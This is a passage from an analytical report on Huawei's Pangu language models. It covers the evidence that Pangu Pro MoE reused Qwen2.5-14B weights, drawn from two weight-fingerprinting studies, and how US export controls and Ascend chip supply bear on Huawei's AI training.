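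Qwen has a far larger following than openPangu. By September 2025, Alibaba had reported more than 600 million downloads of Qwen models and 170,000 derivatives. Huawei has not published a comparable total for openPangu-2.0. Download counts from Hugging Face, the main international site for open models, would exclude downloads from GitCode, but they would also reflect how few developers outside China look on GitCode.

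### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub, arguing that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. An upcycled model can keep the original's attention layers, so HonestAGI looked for traces of Qwen mainly in those layers.

According to The Decoder, Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July, saying it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on Ascend rather than continuing the training of another company's model. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, kept a copy.

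Readers had also noticed Alibaba copyright notices for Qwen in Pangu's code. The laboratory replied that it had used some open-source code from others and followed the applicable rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This is a reasonable explanation, because developers often reuse the code that describes how a model calculates without reusing the weights, which contain what it has learned. The notices therefore don't help settle where Pangu's weights came from.

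Soon afterwards, an anonymous letter appeared on GitHub. Its writer claimed to work on Pangu and alleged that colleagues had retrained other companies' models and presented them as Huawei's own. The allegation remains unproven. The weights are better evidence because anyone can download and examine them.

#### HonestAGI's fingerprint

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method. Each attention layer contains four large matrices of weights, called Q, K, V and O. The method calculates the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Repeating this for every layer gives four curves, one for each type of matrix, that show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last.

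The method then rescales each curve to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and calculates the correlation between the two models' curves. For example, if the spread in three successive layers is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in one model and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 in another, the correlation is 1, because the curves have the same shape even though the second model's values are twice as large. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to match.

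Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the study had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The other layers of the two models also had very similar curves.

Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known origins. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as the original. Two reasoning models that other developers had built from Qwen2.5-7B also closely matched that model's curves. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a dense model. Its curves stayed close to the dense model's.

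This was good reason for suspicion, but not proof. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the fingerprint reduces billions of attention weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, so these numbers contain less information than 192 independent ones would. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some models with only a developer in common came close to Pangu's 0.927. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones reach such a score by chance.

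Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and guessed at its commercial motives, because similar weights can't show what anyone at Huawei knew or intended.

#### Later tests of the fingerprint

The fingerprint scored 0.996 out of 1 at recognising models derived from a common original. The test used LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models that Shao and colleagues assembled in 2025 to evaluate such methods.

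Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, were more critical. They tested several fingerprints on more than 110 pairs of models, divided into three groups: models trained independently, models of different sizes from the same series, and models derived from the same trained weights. HonestAGI's method correctly gave high scores to the last group. But it did the same for many independent pairs, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of pairs from the same series.

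The two results are compatible. The fingerprint rarely misses a derived model and usually separates derived models from the rest, but a high score can have other explanations. Chen and colleagues' derived models had also been changed much less than Pangu Pro MoE would have been. If Huawei did upcycle Qwen2.5-14B, it then changed the architecture and trained the model on trillions of tokens.

#### A direct comparison of the weights

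The most important later study is *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), an August 2025 paper from Tsinghua University. It compared the individual weights of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Pangu had reused Qwen's weights.

Zhang started with the embeddings. In both models, an embedding is a list of 5,120 numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The models have different vocabularies but share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that brings one model's embeddings for these tokens closest to the other's.

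If two companies train their models separately, the meaning of each position in the list is arbitrary, so position 7 in one model has no particular counterpart in the other, and the best rotation mixes all the positions together. But if one model comes from the other, most positions should still have a single counterpart, even if somebody has reordered them. The method looks for the best one-to-one pairing and adds up the strength of the matches. The total, c, would be 5,120 for a perfect match.

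For unrelated models, the probability p of reaching a total of c or more by chance is at most about

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2), with n = 5,120.

The factor n! is the number of possible pairings and corrects for having picked the best one. Because n! is so large, the formula gives no evidence of a relationship until c exceeds about 280. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, c is 3,862, so p is below 10^(−3,000,000). Zhang found similarly strong matches in the attention layers and in the experts that Pangu uses for every token.

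Zhang warns against taking such an extreme number literally, because the formula assumes perfect precision, while models store their weights in rounded form. Zhang suggests that numerical error might, in a bad case, change the total by a factor of two. If the total were halved to 1,931, p would still be around 10^(−790,000).

The comparisons with other models are more persuasive than the exact probability. The test found no relationship between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which have very similar designs. It did find a relationship between Qwen2-7B and its successor Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had trained on a large amount of additional text.

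Zhang also tested whether similar training data could cause a match, which would be an obvious defence for Huawei because most developers train on much the same web pages. Zhang trained four small models, using two datasets and two sets of random starting weights. The models matched when they shared starting weights, even if their data differed, but not when they shared only data.

In principle, Pangu and Qwen could match because they started from the same random numbers. That seems very unlikely to happen by accident at two companies with different software and chips. The test can't show which model came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE came out.

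Zhang's result is much stronger evidence than HonestAGI's, and it is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch. But it comes from a single researcher. Huawei could answer it by publishing versions of the model saved early in training, the earliest of which should not match Qwen if training began with random weights.

#### What this means for the 2025 scores

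Qwen2.5-14B's Apache 2.0 licence would have allowed Huawei to modify the model and release the result, as long as it kept the required notices and said that it had changed the model. Huawei is accused of presenting another company's work as its own.

If Huawei upcycled Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its scores would still measure how well the finished model performs, but Alibaba would deserve part of the credit. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations for that model. Huawei's own run used about 1.2 × 10²⁴. More than half of the computation behind Pangu Pro MoE could therefore have come from Alibaba, and the model's lead over Qwen3-32B would be weak evidence of what Huawei can achieve from scratch on Ascend.

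HonestAGI and Zhang examined only this Pangu model. Their findings don't extend to Pangu Ultra, which is much larger and has 94 layers instead of 48, or to Pangu Ultra MoE and openPangu-2.0. Those models are better evidence of what Huawei can train on its own chips, although their scores also need independent testing.

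## What Huawei's record shows about US export controls

Huawei has trained very large language models without Nvidia chips, but this doesn't prove that export controls have failed. Much of the hardware it used probably came from outside China, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A chip shortage doesn't fully explain the modest size of openPangu-2.0, though, because Huawei had already trained a model that needed almost three times as much computation.

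### The rules in late 2026

In October 2022 the US banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most leading AI chips depend on. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside a processor and feed it data very quickly.

The Trump administration then loosened limits on finished chips. In August 2025 it agreed to speed up licences for the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, in return for 15% of sales, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*. In December it announced it would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia partly drove that decision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip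 Deficit* (2025), which opposes the sales.

Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has judged H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. Forkast reported that purchases had stalled while Chinese regulators decided whether to allow them. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

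A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other companies' data centres abroad. It also requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips, which is a separate concern from competition with Huawei. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

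### The competing interpretations

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He later said that China was only "nanoseconds behind" the US in chipmaking, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes. Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling to China, but the argument that the controls backfire doesn't depend on Huawei having caught up. Restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy Ascend chips. Those sales fund better chips, and the customers' engineers find faults in Huawei's software for Huawei to fix.

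Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales on similar grounds in July 2025, saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Ascend predates the controls, since Huawei released the first version of CANN, its software for programming the chips, in 2018. But the controls probably helped Ascend win customers. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Forkast puts its remaining share at 8%. Beijing contributed to this decline by barring major Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia chips in September 2025, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interprets as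 a sign of confidence in domestic chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations sees the same events as evidence that the controls work. It regards the ban on Nvidia purchases as a negotiating tactic and argues that Huawei is falling further behind. Chris McGuire, who makes this case on ChinaTalk, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, so he also has a stake in the policy.

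Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argues that Chinese models can approach American ones while the US keeps a more important lead in computing power. He says this lead "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). On this view, a good Pangu model would not show that the controls had failed, because they mainly limit how many models a country can train and how many people can use them.

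Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has made more modest claims than some of the company's admirers. In June 2025 he told the *People's Daily* that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that clusters of Huawei chips could make up the difference.

Huawei's record may also be weak evidence about the effects of export controls. Pangu's original team broke up in 2025, the head of Noah's Ark Lab left the following year, and many of the ideas in openPangu-2.0 came from other companies. Poor management or weaker data could hold back a model even if Huawei had plenty of chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba also work under US restrictions, and far more developers build on their models, but the comparison is not quite fair because the US restricts sales to Huawei more tightly than sales to most other Chinese companies.

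### Where Ascend chips come from

A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite the US restrictions. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for up to 1.5 million chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted it.

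Huawei trained both Pangu Ultra MoE and openPangu-2.0 on 910-series chips, so its best-documented training runs partly reflect weak enforcement and don't show what a purely Chinese supply chain can support. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly attributes DeepSeek's success in part to weak enforcement. It predicts that controls will slow and disrupt Huawei and its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, but not stop them.

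The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its design suggests that SMIC has trouble making large dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Suppose that 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, an assumption that Epoch AI uses for illustration. With the same defect density, only 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. Smaller dies waste less of each wafer, but they leave less room for computing circuits. By the Council's measure, both versions of the 950 have less processing power than the 910C.

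SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects a gap of about this size to last until 2030, because US rules keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

Memory is a more urgent problem. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip to use memory that the company designed itself, but Huawei has not said who manufactures that memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November 2026. Epoch AI is somewhat more optimistic about CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and expects its HBM production to grow quickly through 2028.

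### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their sources of memory show how much Huawei still depends on imports:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
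| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and they are much faster on average than Huawei's. To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts each company's output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6%.

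Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's chip production before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected the company to make 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, the number the Council on Foreign Relations had used as a deliberately extreme case. Even in that case, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, so an error of this size in the chip count does not change the conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

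Huawei also appears unable to meet demand. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up. The same month, it shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

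These shortages weaken the case for selling more Nvidia chips to China, at least for now. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. The H200 and the H100 have about the same arithmetic speed, so the chips the US had approved by May would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for 2026. The argument that controls backfire is stronger over a longer period, because high prices and guaranteed customers help pay for new factories and better software.

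The shortages also make it easier to believe Richard Yu's explanation for the modest size of openPangu-2.0, that much of Huawei's computing power was going to other Chinese companies. But this was partly Huawei's choice. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 19,000 H100-equivalents running from June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at 15% of peak speed, half the utilisation that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, the site could have pre-trained openPangu-2.0-Pro in

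3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (19,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.15) ≈ 1.3 million seconds,

or about 15 days. Huawei could therefore have afforded a larger final run if it had turned some customers away. Scarce chips may have done more harm earlier in the project, since failed runs and small experiments can use more computing power than the final run.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Horinger has since grown to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, it is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

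### Who else trains on Ascend

Companies can run a finished model on a new kind of chip more easily than they can train one on it. To run a model, they can divide users' requests among many small groups of processors, and if one group fails, the others keep working. In training, thousands of processors must exchange results at every step for weeks or months, so one faulty chip can hold up the rest.

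DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek has since tailored a model to Huawei's chips and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek wants them for running its models, and as of September 2026 it and other leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips.

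Smuggling helps keep Nvidia chips available in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (plausible range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

Some Chinese companies do train on Ascend. The speech-technology company iFlytek has used it for its Spark language models since 2023, and Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. Both are on the US Entity List, so they have had a stronger reason than most to accept the extra difficulty.

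DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* cites as a sign of progress, is a weaker example. Huawei and Zhejiang University made it by retraining DeepSeek's R1 on 1,000 Ascend chips, which takes far less computing power than training such a model from scratch. The delivery company Meituan makes a more impressive claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

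One successful training run doesn't show how much it would cost to repeat. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of each finished model is C/p, and one success proves only that p is greater than zero. Developers rarely publish their failures, and Huawei's engineers know its chips and software better than any customer does. DeepSeek's failure suggests that p was much lower for outsiders in 2025, even with Huawei's help.

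Ascend also costs more to run. The CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. This is less of an obstacle in China, which has abundant electricity. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. That makes Ascend more competitive for generating text, which depends heavily on memory speed, than for training.

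### The comparison with DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about three times as many as openPangu-2.0-Pro. It uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The usual estimate of training compute gives:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18 billion | 34.4 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
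| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 2.5 times as much computation to train as openPangu-2.0-Pro. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so the difference comes from the number of active parameters. The gap is not enormous by the standards of the field, since the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase takes about eight months.

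This could explain part of any difference in quality, but Huawei could still do a training run of that size under the controls. Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on Ascend chips and announced a year before DeepSeek released V4, took slightly more computation to train than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pangu Ultra was a dense model, a design that most leading Chinese developers had already abandoned for their largest models. A year later, Huawei had a more efficient design but used much less computing power to train it. Huawei's commitments to customers are one likely reason, and the upheaval in the Pangu team may be another.

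DeepSeek offers clearer evidence that the controls have an effect. It has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. The company has no chip business competing for its processors, so its shortage is harder to explain as a choice.
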